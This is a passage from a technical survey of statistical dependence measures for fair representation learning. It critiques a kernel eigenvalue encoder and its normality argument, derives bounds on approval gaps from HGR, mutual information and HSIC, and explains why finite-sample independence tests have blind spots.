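Here j runs over the r coordinates of Z, and b runs over an orthonormal basis of the function space (RKHS) of a kernel on S. HSIC also sums over kernel features of Z, so Dep is HSIC with a linear kernel on Z.

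In the coin example (variance 1 when S = 0, variance 4 when S = 1), Dep is 0 because Z has mean 0 in both groups. Dep misses such cases, but it makes the best encoder easy to compute.

### The encoder as an eigenvalue problem

Each coordinate of Z is a function fⱼ(X) from an RKHS on the input X. Penalising full HSIC would mean putting a second kernel on top of the first, and the penalty would then depend on the encoder's weights in a complicated way. With Dep, the penalty is quadratic in fⱼ. Let C_S be the operator for which ⟨b, C_S f⟩ = Cov(f(X), b(S)). Squared inner products with an orthonormal basis add up to a squared norm, so

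Dep(Z,S) = Σⱼ ‖C_S fⱼ‖² = Σⱼ ⟨fⱼ, C_S*C_S fⱼ⟩,

where * marks the adjoint, the operator version of a transpose.

The same measure, with the target label Y in place of S, stands in for usefulness. The encoder maximises

(1 − λ)·Dep(Z,Y) − λ·Dep(Z,S),

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on hiding S. The coordinates of Z must also be uncorrelated with variance 1, apart from a small term γ that adds numerical stability. This constraint removes no information, because an invertible linear map can bring any representation into this form (after dropping redundant coordinates), and a later predictor can undo the map. It also largely stops the encoder from lowering the penalty by shrinking Z, which is possible with HSIC at a fixed bandwidth.

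Maximising a quadratic expression under a quadratic constraint leads to a generalised eigenvalue problem:

[(1 − λ)·C_Y*C_Y − λ·C_S*C_S] f = τ·(Σ_X + γI) f,

where Σ_X is the covariance operator of the kernel features of X. The best r coordinates are the eigenfunctions with the r largest eigenvalues τ, and the objective equals the sum of those eigenvalues. An extra coordinate helps only if its eigenvalue is positive, so counting the positive eigenvalues gives the best number of dimensions.

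For example, suppose X has two uncorrelated coordinates with variance 1. The label has a covariance of 0.5 with each of them, and the sensitive attribute has a covariance of 0.6 with the second only. With linear kernels and no γ, the operator on the left is the matrix

(1 − λ)·[0.25, 0.25; 0.25, 0.25] − λ·[0, 0; 0, 0.36].

At λ = 0, the best encoder weights both coordinates equally. At λ = 0.5, the eigenvalues are 0.19 and −0.12, and the best encoder is Z = 0.89·X₁ + 0.46·X₂. This increase in λ lowers Dep(Z,S) from 0.18 to 0.07, but lowers Dep(Z,Y) only from 0.50 to 0.45. A second dimension would lower the objective by 0.12, so one dimension is best.

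The solution is a global optimum, which adversarial training does not guarantee. An exact solution for n people takes time proportional to n³, but approximating the kernel with d random features reduces this to d³. Sadeghi and colleagues also prove that a linear regression on Z recovers E[Y|X], the prediction of Y from X with the lowest expected squared error, when λ = 0, Y has a linear kernel and γ goes to zero.

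### The normality argument

Sadeghi and Boddeti (2021), in *On the Fundamental Trade-offs in Learning Invariant Representations*, an early version of the same paper, state that these covariances capture "all modes of non-linear dependence" even though Z stays untransformed. Their argument, which the later version spells out, runs as follows:

1. On a sample of n people, Z = ΘV, where V lists the n kernel values k(xᵢ,X) and Θ is a matrix with r rows. If n is large and r is small, Z is a low-dimensional projection of a high-dimensional vector.
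2. Low-dimensional projections of high-dimensional data are approximately normal.
3. If Z and b(S) are jointly normal and have zero covariance, they are independent.

Z is algebraically a projection of high-dimensional data, but if X is a single number, all n entries of V are functions of that number, so V moves along a curve however large n is. The paper also assumes that the encoder's RKHS can approximate any measurable function of X, which conflicts with normality. If every function of the form ΘV were roughly normal, a function that closely approximates a yes-or-no classifier would have to be roughly normal too. When λ = 0 and X determines a binary label, the ideal one-dimensional Z takes only two values.

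The argument relies on theorems about typical projections. Diaconis and Freedman (1984), in *Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit*, show that most projections are approximately Gaussian under suitable conditions. *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (2008) describes these conditions informally as requiring that the data vectors have nearly the same length and be nearly orthogonal to one another. Hall and Li (1993), in *On almost Linearity of Low Dimensional Projections from High Dimensional Data*, prove a related result that, for most projections, the average of every other projection given that one is nearly a straight line.

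Training selects Θ for its relation to Y and S, so the resulting projection is not a typical one, and a projection that separates people by label is likely to have several peaks. A search can find non-normal projections even in pure noise. *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I* (Huang, Sellke and Sun, 2026) considers M points drawn from a standard normal distribution in N dimensions. All projections look normal when M is much larger than N, but non-normal ones exist when the two are comparable. The paper determines exactly which distributions a large class of algorithms, including many gradient-based ones, can produce. *Projection pursuit in high dimensions* (Bickel, Kur and Nadler, 2018) showed that when N is much larger than M, one can make the projected sample follow almost any distribution by choosing the direction.

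In the formula Z = ΘV, the vector V has as many entries as there are people, so M and N are equal. With the random features used in practice, there are about 60 people per feature in the paper's artificial experiment and about 11 in its smaller census experiment, so noise is less of a concern. But the encoder can still find non-normal projections that reflect real structure in the data.

The paper's convergence theorem has a similar gap. It bounds the difference between the best objective value on a sample and the best value in the population. However, the proof applies an error bound for a fixed encoder to an encoder chosen using the sample, which requires a stronger argument.

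Typical projections can also violate the premise. *On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions* (2011) describes the more general result that most projections look like a scale mixture of Gaussians, a mixture of normal distributions with the same mean but different variances. The coin example is such a mixture. Suppose X has 1,000 independent coordinates, all N(0,1) when S = 0 and all N(0,4) when S = 1. Projecting X onto any unit vector then gives exactly the Z of the coin example. Dep is 0 for all of these projections, although the length of X predicts S almost perfectly.

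Zero covariance implies independence for jointly normal variables, but no function of a binary attribute is normal. Normality of Z alone is not enough. Let Z be N(0,1), and let S = 1 whenever |Z| exceeds 0.674, which happens half the time. Z is exactly normal and averages 0 in both groups, so Dep is 0, but Z determines S. For categorical attributes, it would be enough to assume that Z is normal within each group, with the same covariance matrix in all of them. The groups could then differ only in their means, which Dep does compare. The coin example does not meet this assumption because its groups are normal but have different variances.

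A nonlinear encoder does not make up for the missing kernel on Z, even though it can compute Z² itself. The penalty applies only to the functions that the encoder outputs, and a later predictor can square those outputs.

The optimal encoder can even reveal S completely. Suppose Y is 0 when S = 0, and +1 or −1 with equal probability when S = 1. Let the encoder's input be Y, with Gaussian kernels throughout. Apart from constants, every function of Y is a combination of Y and |Y|, and |Y| equals S. Dep penalises |Y| but not Y, which averages 0 in both groups. At a high enough λ, the eigenvalue for |Y| is negative, so the best encoder outputs only a multiple of Y. Dep(Z,S) is then 0, but S can be recovered exactly by checking whether Z is zero.

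### Mean independence and the squared-error adversary

Sadeghi and colleagues acknowledge that without normality, Dep measures only whether Z is mean independent of S. This matches the rule that Diz-Castro and colleagues prove for HSIC with one linear kernel. Sadeghi and colleagues describe Dep as how well Z can be predicted from S, measured by squared error, whereas someone trying to uncover a sensitive attribute would predict S from Z.

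An adversary that predicts S from Z with squared error has the opposite weakness, since it cannot detect any remaining dependence once S is mean independent of Z. The table compares the two measures on three earlier examples, assuming an ideal adversary.

| Example | Dep | Squared-error adversary | HGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin example | 0 | detects dependence | 0.40 |
| Z is a cosine, S is the sine of the same normally distributed angle | above 0 | detects nothing | about 1 |
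| Z and S are the coordinates of a uniform point in a disc | 0 | detects nothing | 1/3 |

For a categorical attribute with one-hot coding, the adversary is a more complete check than Dep, although Sadeghi and colleagues present the second row as a reason to prefer Dep. With this coding, mean independence of S from Z is full independence, so an ideal adversary detects any dependence. Dep misses any difference between groups that leaves their means equal. Fairness datasets usually record sex and race as categories, so this case is common.

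### The cosine and sine experiment

To compare methods, Sadeghi and colleagues built an artificial dataset from four independent standard normal variables, U₁ to U₄. The encoder observes cos(πUᵢ/6) for each of them, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.005. The sensitive attribute consists of the sines of the first two angles and the cosines of the other two. The label records which of the |Uᵢ| exceed 0.6744, giving 16 classes. They drew 18,000 samples and divided them equally into training, validation and test sets.

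The experiments ran each method with 100 values of λ, then measured the KCC between the resulting representation Z and S with Gaussian kernels. The paper's own method covered almost the whole range from high accuracy to near-zero KCC. The squared-error adversaries covered only a small part of it and never reached zero KCC, because they cannot predict the first two sines from the cosines.

Another competing method used a neural encoder trained with an HSIC penalty. Its trade-off between accuracy and KCC was worse, even though HSIC with characteristic kernels is the stronger measure. Sadeghi and colleagues attribute this to gradient training, which may not find the best encoder. If so, a weaker measure that can be optimised exactly may give better results than a stronger one that is hard to optimise.

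The number of dimensions may also explain this. The competing methods always used 15 dimensions, while the eigenvalue method used fewer as λ rose. When Sadeghi and colleagues fixed their own method at 15 dimensions, it had a worse trade-off and also failed to reach independence.

The experiment could not have exposed the weakness of Dep. Apart from the noise, S almost completely determines X, because two of the cosines are part of S and the sines determine the other two except when |U| exceeds 3. Any Z that carries information about X is therefore nearly a function of S, and its average changes with S. In this dataset, Dep can be close to zero only if Z is almost entirely noise.

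### Census records and face images

The other experiments used real data. Sadeghi and colleagues took the records of 76,225 people in Washington and 196,967 in New York from Folktables, a collection of US census records. The label was employment status and the sensitive attribute was age. They also used CelebA, which contains 202,599 photographs of celebrities. Its label was whether a person has high cheekbones, and the sensitive attribute combined sex and age into four categories.

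The eigenvalue method had the best trade-offs on the census data, although in New York it did not cover the full range of fairness levels. Adversarial training gave unstable results there. Removing age from the input made the trade-offs slightly worse because the encoder had less information. On CelebA, an earlier method with linear kernels on both Y and S did equally well. Sadeghi and colleagues explain that a linear kernel on one-hot categories is as good as a more complex one. The experiment therefore shows no benefit from transforming S when it is categorical.

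The fairness score in these experiments was the variance, across groups, of the probability of each predicted label. It measures parity for one classifier trained to predict employment or cheekbones. Sadeghi and colleagues did not report probes trained to recover age or sex from Z, so the results do not show how much a different predictor could learn about S.

### What plots of Dep against KCC can show

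As evidence that Dep captures all modes of dependence, Sadeghi and colleagues plot it against KCC for the encoders from the artificial experiment, and the two rise together. They find a similar pattern between Dep and the fairness score on the real datasets. They emphasise that Dep approaches zero as KCC or the fairness score does.

Even ordinary covariance passes this test. To protect S, the converse must hold, with KCC small whenever Dep is small.

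The plot for artificial data gives some support for the converse, because the encoders with the lowest Dep also had low KCC. The encoders were trained against Dep, which strengthens that support, since optimising a measure tends to expose its weaknesses. But all the points come from one distribution, in which a low Dep leaves Z with little information of any kind. The coin example would appear on the plot at a Dep of 0 and a KCC of 0.40. The plots for real data are weaker evidence, since a classifier can satisfy parity even if Z reveals S.

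A more informative test would use data in which groups have equal means but differ in variance or shape. One could train encoders at several values of λ, then train flexible probes to recover S from each representation. If the probes recovered S even when Dep was low, the normality argument would not hold in practice.

### U-FaTE

Dehdashtian and colleagues reused Dep in U-FaTE, a method for estimating the best accuracy attainable at each level of fairness. They describe the 2022 method as measuring "full statistical dependence" and say its measure captures linear and nonlinear dependence "under mild assumptions". They class LEACE, a linear concept-erasure method, as measuring only linear dependence. For a categorical attribute, however, Dep is zero when all groups have the same mean representation, which is the same condition LEACE enforces. Dep differs in applying this condition to the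 output of a nonlinear encoder.

U-FaTE adds a neural network in front of the kernel encoder to handle raw images. Training alternates between solving the eigenvalue problem with the network fixed and updating the network with the encoder fixed. Z has one dimension in all three of U-FaTE's main datasets, so for a categorical attribute the penalty compares only the group averages of a single number.

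Dehdashtian and colleagues estimate two limits. The data-space trade-off is the best that any encoder could achieve from the input X. The label-space trade-off is the best achievable with perfect information, when the representation can also use Y and S directly. For equalized odds, the label-space limit is close to 100% accuracy at every level of fairness, because a perfect predictor satisfies the criterion.

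They then compared these limits with more than 900 supervised image models and more than 100 zero-shot models, which classify images by matching them to text descriptions without training on the task. On CelebA, the zero-shot models were far from the data-space limit. The best supervised models came close to it in accuracy, but their equalized-odds gaps exceeded 11% and their parity gaps exceeded 20%. On FairFace, a dataset of faces labelled by race, sex and age, more accurate zero-shot models tended to be less fair, while more accurate supervised models tended to have smaller equalized-odds gaps.

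These fairness scores come directly from each model's predictions, so the weakness of Dep does not affect them, but it can affect the estimated limits. If Dep fails to penalise some dependence, U-FaTE may miss encoders that would be fairer at the same accuracy, and the estimated limit will then understate how fair a model can be. The estimates could also be too optimistic, because Dehdashtian and colleagues computed them on all the available data without holding out a test set. They acknowledge that U-FaTE is not guaranteed to find the optimum and that its estimates are probably suboptimal.

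This makes it harder to interpret Dehdashtian and colleagues' finding that a few supervised models on FairFace did better than the estimated data-space limit. They suggest that these models benefited from larger training datasets, which is plausible, but a limit that was too pessimistic would produce the same result.

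## What a small value guarantees about downstream predictors

Suppose an auditor knows the exact population value of a dependence measure, which is small but not zero. The auditor wants to know how differently a predictor that someone else later builds on the representation Z can treat the groups. Maximal correlation (HGR) limits this difference for every predictor, though the limit is weak for small groups. HSIC with a Gaussian kernel limits it only for very smooth predictors.

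### Maximal correlation and approval rates

Let S be binary with P(S=1) = p, and let h be a yes-or-no predictor that approves a share q of the population. Write Δ for the difference in approval rates between the two groups. The covariance of h(Z) and S is p(1 − p)Δ, and their standard deviations are √(q(1 − q)) and √(p(1 − p)). Their correlation cannot exceed HGR, because h is one of the functions over which HGR takes its supremum. Therefore

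|Δ| ≤ HGR · √( q(1 − q) / (p(1 − p)) ).

Calmon and colleagues prove an equivalent inequality for discrete variables. It limits how often a yes-or-no function of one variable can agree with a yes-or-no function of the other. They note that Witsenhausen had an analogous result.

In the coin example (variance 1 when S = 0, variance 4 when S = 1), the best rule approves people with |Z| above about 1.36. It approves 33.5% of the population, and HGR is 0.40, so the limit on its gap is 0.40 · 0.472/0.5, or about 0.38. The actual gap is 0.32. The limit is highest for predictors that approve half the population, where it equals HGR/(2√(p(1 − p))). When the groups are the same size, this is HGR itself, so no predictor in the coin example can have a gap above 0.40. The argument also applies to numerical scores, with the score's standard deviation replacing √(q(1 − q)).

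When few people are approved, a small difference between two groups' approval rates can still be a large ratio. With two groups of equal size, an HGR of 0.1 and an overall approval rate of 2%, the gap is at most 2.8 percentage points. That allows rates of 3.4% and 0.6%, so one group could be approved less than a fifth as often as the other. This matters in employment because the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission compares approval rates by their ratio, as Lee and colleagues mention.

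### Small groups

The factor 1/(2√(p(1 − p))) is 1 for equal groups, 2.3 when one group makes up 5% of the population, 5 at 1% and 16 at 0.1%. For a 1% group, an auditor who wants to keep every gap below 5 percentage points needs an HGR below 0.01.

If the wide group in the coin example shrinks to 5% of the population, HGR falls slightly, to 0.36. The limit on the same rule's gap rises from 0.38 to 0.65, although the actual gap is still 0.32.

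A small group can face a large gap even when HGR is low, so a sharper inequality would not solve the problem. Suppose S = 1 for 1% of people, and Z is binary and equals 1 for 90% of them and 50% of everyone else. HGR is only 0.08, but a predictor that approves everyone with Z = 1 has a gap of 40 percentage points.

For an attribute with more than two categories, the function that equals 1/P(s) in category s, −1/P(t) in category t and 0 elsewhere gives a similar limit on the gap between those two categories:

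|Δ| ≤ HGR · √( q(1 − q) · (1/P(s) + 1/P(t)) ).

With nine equal-sized age groups, the gap between any two is at most 2.1 times HGR. For equalized odds, the same formulas apply among people who share a label, with p, q and HGR all computed within that label. The bound can be very weak for a minority with a rare label, because that group may be tiny.

### Recovering functions of the attribute

HGR also limits how well anyone can recover S. Calmon and colleagues show that for any function g(S) with variance 1, the best prediction from Z has a mean squared error of at least 1 − HGR².

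HGR² is only the largest of the principal inertia components, and the others show which functions are better protected. According to Wang, Vo and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy with Estimation Guarantees*, the smallest possible error for g(S) is

Σᵢ wᵢ² (1 − λᵢ),

where λᵢ is the i-th component and wᵢ is the correlation between g(S) and the function of S that belongs to it. Suppose S has three categories and the two components are 0.25 and 0.01. HGR is then 0.5 and guarantees an error of at least 0.75. A function with equal weight on both components has an error of 0.87, and one that depends only on the second has an error of 0.99. The same paper gives 1 − χ² as a lower limit on the error for every function. This limit is never better than the one from HGR, since χ² is the sum of all the components, and it is empty once χ² reaches 1.

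Limiting how well Z predicts one attribute only partly limits how well it predicts correlated attributes. If Z explains 1% of the variance of one attribute, and a second attribute has a correlation of 0.9 with the first, Z can still explain up to 27% of the variance of the second.

Calmon and colleagues also bound the advantage in guessing, which is how much more often someone who sees Z guesses correctly than someone who always names the most likely value. For any function of a discrete S, the advantage is at most HGR. If S has M equally likely values, the advantage in guessing S itself is at most HGR·(1 − 1/M). In the coin example, this bound is 0.20 and the actual advantage is 0.16. *Bounds on inference* (2013), an earlier paper with similar results, is motivated by cryptography, where semantic security requires that an adversary gain almost no advantage in guessing any function of a secret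 message.

A low guessing advantage does not guarantee parity. In the example with the 1% group, even people with Z = 1 have less than a 2% chance of belonging to the group. The best guess is therefore S = 0 whether or not Z is known, so the advantage is zero even though the approval gap is 40 points.

An encoder can sometimes make Z exactly independent of S while still revealing something about its input X. Calmon and colleagues prove that when X has no more possible values than S, this is possible only if the smallest principal inertia component of S and X is zero. If X has more possible values than S, there is always a nonconstant function f(X) that averages zero in every group. An encoder can then output 1 with probability 1/2 + c·f(X), for a small constant c, and 0 otherwise. This output depends on X but equals 1 with probability 1/2 in every group. It may not help predict the label.

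### Total variation and mutual information

For a binary attribute, the total variation distance (TV) between the two groups' distributions of Z is exactly the worst approval gap, because a yes-or-no predictor is just a choice of region to approve. In the coin example it is 0.32. (The distance of the joint distribution from independence, used earlier for HGR, is 2p(1 − p) times this one.)

With equal groups, TV and HGR limit each other. Let D = 2·P(S=1|Z) − 1, which is −1 or 1 when Z reveals S and 0 when it says nothing. TV is the average of |D|, and HGR² is the average of D². Since |D| never exceeds 1,

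TV² ≤ HGR² ≤ TV.

In the coin example, these numbers are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.32. So with equal groups, a low HGR guarantees a small worst gap, and a small worst gap guarantees a fairly low HGR.

Mutual information limits the gap through Pinsker's inequality, which states that the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two distributions, in nats, is at least twice their squared TV. Mutual information is the average divergence of each group's distribution from that of the whole population. The group with S = 1 is at a distance of (1 − p)·TV from the population, and the group with S = 0 is at a distance of p·TV. Adding the two contributions gives I(Z;S) ≥ 2p(1 − p)·TV², so

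|Δ| ≤ √( I(Z;S) / (2p(1 − p)) ).

The mutual information in the coin example is 0.093 nats, which gives a limit of 0.43. *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* proves a result of this type for any decision algorithm that uses only Z and extends it to attributes with more than two values.

When dependence is weak and S is binary, mutual information is close to HGR²/2, and the limit it gives is almost the same as HGR's. When the groups are equal in size, mutual information is never below HGR²/2, so HGR's limit is always at least as tight. Mutual information has the same problem with small groups. For the exposed rare category discussed under maximal correlation, mutual information is tiny, but its limit is above 1 and so rules out nothing.

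The choice between these measures can also depend on practical constraints. Vologdin, Tao and Gilad (2026), in *Measuring Database Unfairness via Dependency Quantification Under Differential Privacy*, measure unfairness in databases while adding noise to protect individual records. They replace mutual information with a measure based on total variation, because a single record can change mutual information so much that hiding the change would require a lot of noise.

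### What HSIC limits

*Statistical Depth Meets Machine Learning* (2021) points out that MMD and total variation have the same form. Each is the largest difference between a function's averages under two distributions, taken over a set of allowed functions. Total variation allows every function with values between 0 and 1, whereas MMD allows functions of norm at most 1 in the kernel's function space (RKHS).

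HSIC inherits this restriction. The covariance of f(Z) and g(S) is at most ‖f‖·‖g‖ times the largest singular value of the cross-covariance operator, which cannot exceed √HSIC. Therefore

|Cov(f(Z), g(S))| ≤ √HSIC · ‖f‖ · ‖g‖.

For binary S, the group averages of f can differ by at most ‖f‖·MMD. In the coin example with a Gaussian kernel and σ = 1, MMD is 0.31. The score f(z) = exp(−z²/2) has norm 1, so its group averages can differ by at most 0.31. They are 0.71 and 0.45, a difference of 0.26.

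The inequality is useful only when the predictor's norm in the Gaussian RKHS is finite and not too large. A threshold rule jumps from 0 to 1, but every function in this space is continuous, so the rule is outside the space and the inequality doesn't bound its gap. The logistic regression curve is also outside the space, even though it is smooth. Functions in the space equal their Taylor series everywhere, but the series of the logistic curve 1/(1 + exp(−z)) around zero diverges when |z| > π. Smooth functions in the space can approximate a threshold, but their norms grow without limit as the approximation improves.

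This problem does not arise if Z takes only K values and has a one-hot kernel. Every yes-or-no rule then has a finite norm, and its gap is at most √K/2 times the MMD. When K = 2, the largest gap equals this bound.

For continuous Z, HSIC can be close to zero even when Z reveals S completely. Let Z be uniform on [0,1], and let S = 1 when sin(2πmZ) is positive and 0 otherwise. The two groups then occupy 2m alternating bands of equal width. Anyone who knows the bands can read off S without error, so HGR and total variation are both 1 for every m. As m grows, the bands become much narrower than the kernel's bandwidth, and each person has almost as many close neighbours in the other group as in their own. For large m,

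HSIC ≈ (1 − exp(−1/(2σ²))) / (16m²).

With σ = 1, HSIC is 0.028 at m = 1, 0.00025 at m = 10 and 0.0000025 at m = 100. These values are consistent with the inequality because the functions that separate the groups have large norms. An RKHS function whose group averages differ by 1 needs a norm of at least 22 at m = 10 and 225 at m = 100.

The table compares the limits on the worst approval gap, which is 0.32 in the coin example and 1 in the sine example.

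| Measure | Limit on the gap | Coin example | Sine example, m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | TV | 0.32 | 1 |
| HGR | HGR / (2√(p(1 − p))) | 0.40 | 1 |
| Mutual information | √(I / (2p(1 − p))) | 0.43 | above 1 |
| HSIC, Gaussian kernel | none | none (HSIC = 0.012) | none (HSIC = 0.00025) |

*Hilbert space embeddings and metrics on probability measures* (2009) proves that, for a broad class of kernels, two different distributions can have an arbitrarily small MMD even when some bounded function has substantially different averages under them. The paper's example closely resembles the alternating bands discussed under HSIC, and the estimated MMD shrinks as the bands get narrower.

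A kernel whose spectrum decays more slowly can reduce the problem. At an angular frequency of 6, the spectrum of the Gaussian kernel with σ = 1 is about 1/66,000,000 of its value at zero. For the Laplace kernel exp(−|d|), where d is the distance between two points, the ratio is 1/37. But no bounded continuous kernel avoids the problem in the sine example, because both groups' distributions approach the same uniform distribution as m grows.

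### The case for smooth predictors

*Learning fair representation with a parametric integral probability metric* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2022) argues that since the encoder is already a complicated function, it is reasonable to expect the predictor on top of it to be linear or otherwise smooth. If so, anyone building a predictor is unlikely to choose one with dozens of alternating bands.

One penalty is the largest difference between the groups in the average output of a single logistic unit. If it is small, the groups' average scores are provably also close for a large class of smooth predictors, including all functions in a Gaussian RKHS with norms below a fixed limit. For a wider class, which shallow networks can approximate well, the bound on the gap shrinks only as the cube root of the penalty. Both results leave their constants unspecified, so neither can convert a measured penalty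 into a gap in percentage points.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *ReLU integral probability metric and its applications*, consider the Gaussian RKHS too small and extend the guarantee to less smooth predictors. They replace the logistic unit with a ReLU unit, max(θ·z + μ, 0), where θ has length 1. If Z has d dimensions and the predictor has roughly β bounded derivatives, the gap in average scores is at most proportional to the penalty when β is above (d + 3)/2. When β is below that threshold, the bound is proportional to the penalty raised to the power 2β/(d + 3).

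This power can be very small. Kim and colleagues used a 60-dimensional representation for the Adult census data. In 60 dimensions, the power is 2/63 for a predictor with only one bounded derivative, so making the penalty 1,000 times smaller lowers the bound on the gap by only 20%. For the bound to be proportional to the penalty, the predictor needs at least 32 bounded derivatives. The guarantee is much better for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. If each unit has the form above, the gap is at most the penalty times the sum of the network's absolute output weights.

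Cut-offs are a more basic problem, since they are often used to turn a smooth score into a yes-or-no decision. Suppose everyone in one group scores 0.49 and everyone in the other scores 0.51. The averages differ by only 0.02, but a cut-off of 0.5 rejects everyone in the first group and approves everyone in the second. The theorems of Kim and colleagues and of Park and colleagues do not cover cut-offs.

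Park and colleagues also report the approval gap averaged over all cut-offs between 0 and 1, which equals the largest difference in group averages over all functions of the score with slope at most 1. In the example, the average is 0.02, because only 2% of cut-offs fall between the two scores. A limit on smooth functions can therefore protect against a cut-off chosen without regard to the scores, but not against the worst one.

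An auditor who knows the cut-off can do better by replacing the jump with a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 just below it. The approval gap is then at most the difference between the two groups' average ramp values, plus the share of the less-approved group whose scores fall on the ramp. If few people score near the cut-off, the ramp can be wide, and a limit on smooth functions becomes useful again.

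Smoothness also depends on the units of Z. The tests in *Controllable Guarantees* allow users to rescale the representation before training a classifier, as is common in practice. If an encoder lowers HSIC by shrinking Z by a factor of 100, a predictor that is smooth in the standardised units is 100 times steeper in the original units, which the auditor used to compute HSIC.

Experiments give the reply some support. On a dataset of health insurance claims with age as the sensitive attribute, Kim and colleagues trained support vector machines on the learned representation and measured the gap in yes-or-no decisions. For one diagnosis, the gap was 0.30 without a fairness penalty and 0.14 with it, while accuracy fell from 76% to 73%. But all their predictors were linear models, kernel machines or networks with at most two hidden layers. They did not test decision trees, which are common for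 this kind of data and are not smooth. In the sine example with m = 10, a tree with 20 leaves recovers S exactly.

The reply is therefore most convincing when the encoder's owner also controls the predictor, the scaling and the cut-offs. It is much weaker if strangers use the representation, and it does not work for privacy, because someone who wants to recover S can choose whichever predictor recovers it best.

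## What a finite sample can show about independence

The limits on approval gaps require the population value of a dependence measure, but an auditor has only a sample. Standard tests can show that a representation Z and a sensitive attribute S are dependent, but it is much harder to show that they are independent, or nearly so. If Z is continuous, it is impossible without further assumptions.

### Permutation tests

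A permutation test compares the dependence in a sample with the dependence that chance alone would produce. The auditor computes a statistic such as HSIC, then shuffles the attribute values among the people B times and recomputes the statistic after each shuffle. Shuffling breaks any link between Z and S without changing the values of either. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles with a statistic at least as large as the real one) / (1 + B),

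and the auditor rejects independence if p is at most α, usually 0.05. According to Berrett, Kontoyiannis and Samworth (2020), in *Optimal Rates for Independence Testing via U-Statistic Permutation Tests*, 99 shuffles is a common choice.

If Z and S are independent, the real dataset has the same distribution as a shuffled one, so its statistic is equally likely to have any rank among the B + 1 values. The test is therefore valid, meaning that its false-alarm rate is at most α for any sample size and any distributions of Z and S. The upward bias of the HSIC estimate does not raise this rate, because estimates from the shuffled datasets have the same bias.

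In the earlier sample of four people, Z was −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2, S was 1 for the outer two, and the HSIC estimate was 0.208. Shuffling S divides the four people into pairs in three equally likely ways, with estimates of 0.217, 0.208 and 0.092. Two of these three are at least as large as the observed estimate, so the p-value is 2/3 and the estimate is no evidence of dependence.

Failing to reject independence is not evidence of independence. The threshold α limits false alarms, but an auditor who wants to approve a representation needs a limit on missed leaks. Suppose a decision rule approves 52.5% of one group and 47.5% of the other, and the auditor samples 100 people from each. A 5% test detects this gap only about 11% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 1,570 people per group. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) uses the term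 "no-power zone" for subgroups too small for a test to reject fairness, and recommends calculating the smallest disparity that a test could detect at each subgroup size.

Enough data gives an accurate estimate of how much a single decision rule's output depends on the sensitive attribute. But a representation has to be safe for every rule that might use it, and any given test, at any given sample size, can miss some leaks of the attribute.

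### The bisection expanding cross

*BET on Independence* (Zhang, 2019) illustrates this with a sequence of distributions called the bisection expanding cross. Z and S both lie between 0 and 1, and at level 1 the point (Z,S) is uniformly distributed along the two diagonals of the unit square. Level 2 divides the square into four smaller squares and uses the diagonals of each. Each further level halves the side of the squares, so level 4 has 64 small crosses.

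Z and S are each uniformly distributed at every level. The crosses have no area, so an independent pair would land on them with probability 0. The total variation distance from independence is therefore at its maximum of 1. Maximal correlation (HGR) is also 1, because Z and S are always equally far from the centre of the small square that contains the point (Z, S).

Each small square has probability equal to its area, as it would under independence. As the squares shrink, the joint distribution function P(Z ≤ z, S ≤ s) approaches zs, its value under independence. At level 4 the two differ by at most 1/1024. With 20,000 points, the sampling error of this difference in the middle of the unit square is about 0.0018, nearly twice that maximum.

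In Zhang's simulations, many tests based on kernels or distribution functions had no power at level 4 even with 20,000 points, even though the pattern was easy to see in a scatter plot.

### Why every valid test has blind spots

Zhang proves that no valid test can reliably detect every dependence of a given strength from a finite sample, provided the test meets a technical condition on the boundary of its rejection region. For a given sample size n, strength δ and such a test at level α, and for any ε > 0, there is a distribution at total variation distance at least δ from independence under which the test rejects independence with probability at most α + ε.

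For any fixed n, the distribution of n points on the cross converges to that of n independent pairs as the level rises. The probability that the test rejects independence therefore converges to its false-alarm rate, which is at most α. So for every sample size, there is a level of the cross at which the test is hardly more likely to detect the dependence than to raise a false alarm.

Berrett and colleagues prove a similar theorem in which the strength of dependence is the squared difference between the joint density and the product of the marginal densities, integrated over all pairs. Suppose Z and S are uniform on [0,1], and consider joint densities of the form

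1 + ρ·p(z)·q(s),

where p and q are waves that average 0 and have mean square 1. Each such density has strength ρ², whatever the frequencies of its waves. The patterns for different frequencies are uncorrelated with one another, so a test that is sensitive to some of them has less sensitivity left for the rest. Among any M patterns, there is at least one that the test rejects with probability at most

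α + √( α·((1 + ρ²)ⁿ − 1) / M ).

With α = 0.05, ρ = 0.1 and n = 1,000, a test designed for one known pattern of dependence can detect it about 94% of the time. But 648 frequencies for each variable give about 420,000 patterns, and every valid test will miss at least one of them at least 90% of the time. Because there are infinitely many frequencies, no valid test is uniformly consistent, meaning that no single sample size is enough to reliably detect every pattern of a given strength.

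For a binary attribute, the argument is simpler and resembles a proof in *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations*. Suppose the range of Z is divided into 100 million equally likely cells, and a fair coin toss for each cell decides the value of S for everyone in it. In a sample of 1,000 people, the chance that any two share a cell is about 0.5%. If no two do, the sampled values of S are independent coin tosses. A valid 5% test therefore rejects at most 5.5% of the time, averaged over all possible outcomes of the tosses. For at least one outcome, the test's rejection rate is no higher than this average, even though Z determines S exactly in that population.

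### Consistency against each fixed alternative

A permutation test based on HSIC with characteristic kernels detects any fixed form of dependence once the sample is large enough, because the true HSIC is a fixed positive number while the values from shuffled data shrink in proportion to 1/n. *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (Sutherland, 2026) gives a more general result that there are valid tests of independence that converge to the correct verdict, with probability 1, for every possible distribution.

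This does not contradict the impossibility theorems, because the sample size required depends on the distribution. In the earlier example where the sign of sin(2πmZ) determines S, HSIC is roughly proportional to 1/m². Sampling error alone produces an average HSIC estimate of about 0.038/n. The true HSIC equals this average when the sample has about 150 people for m = 10, 15,000 for m = 100 and 1.5 million for m = 1,000. An auditor who does not know m cannot tell whether the sample is large enough.

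A test's designer therefore has to choose which kinds of dependence to prioritise. Berrett (2022) remarks in *Discussion of 'Multiscale Fisher's independence test for multivariate dependence'* that studying power is "necessarily more subjective" than studying validity. Most tests favour low frequencies, but one could design a test for any frequencies of interest.

### Assuming smoothness

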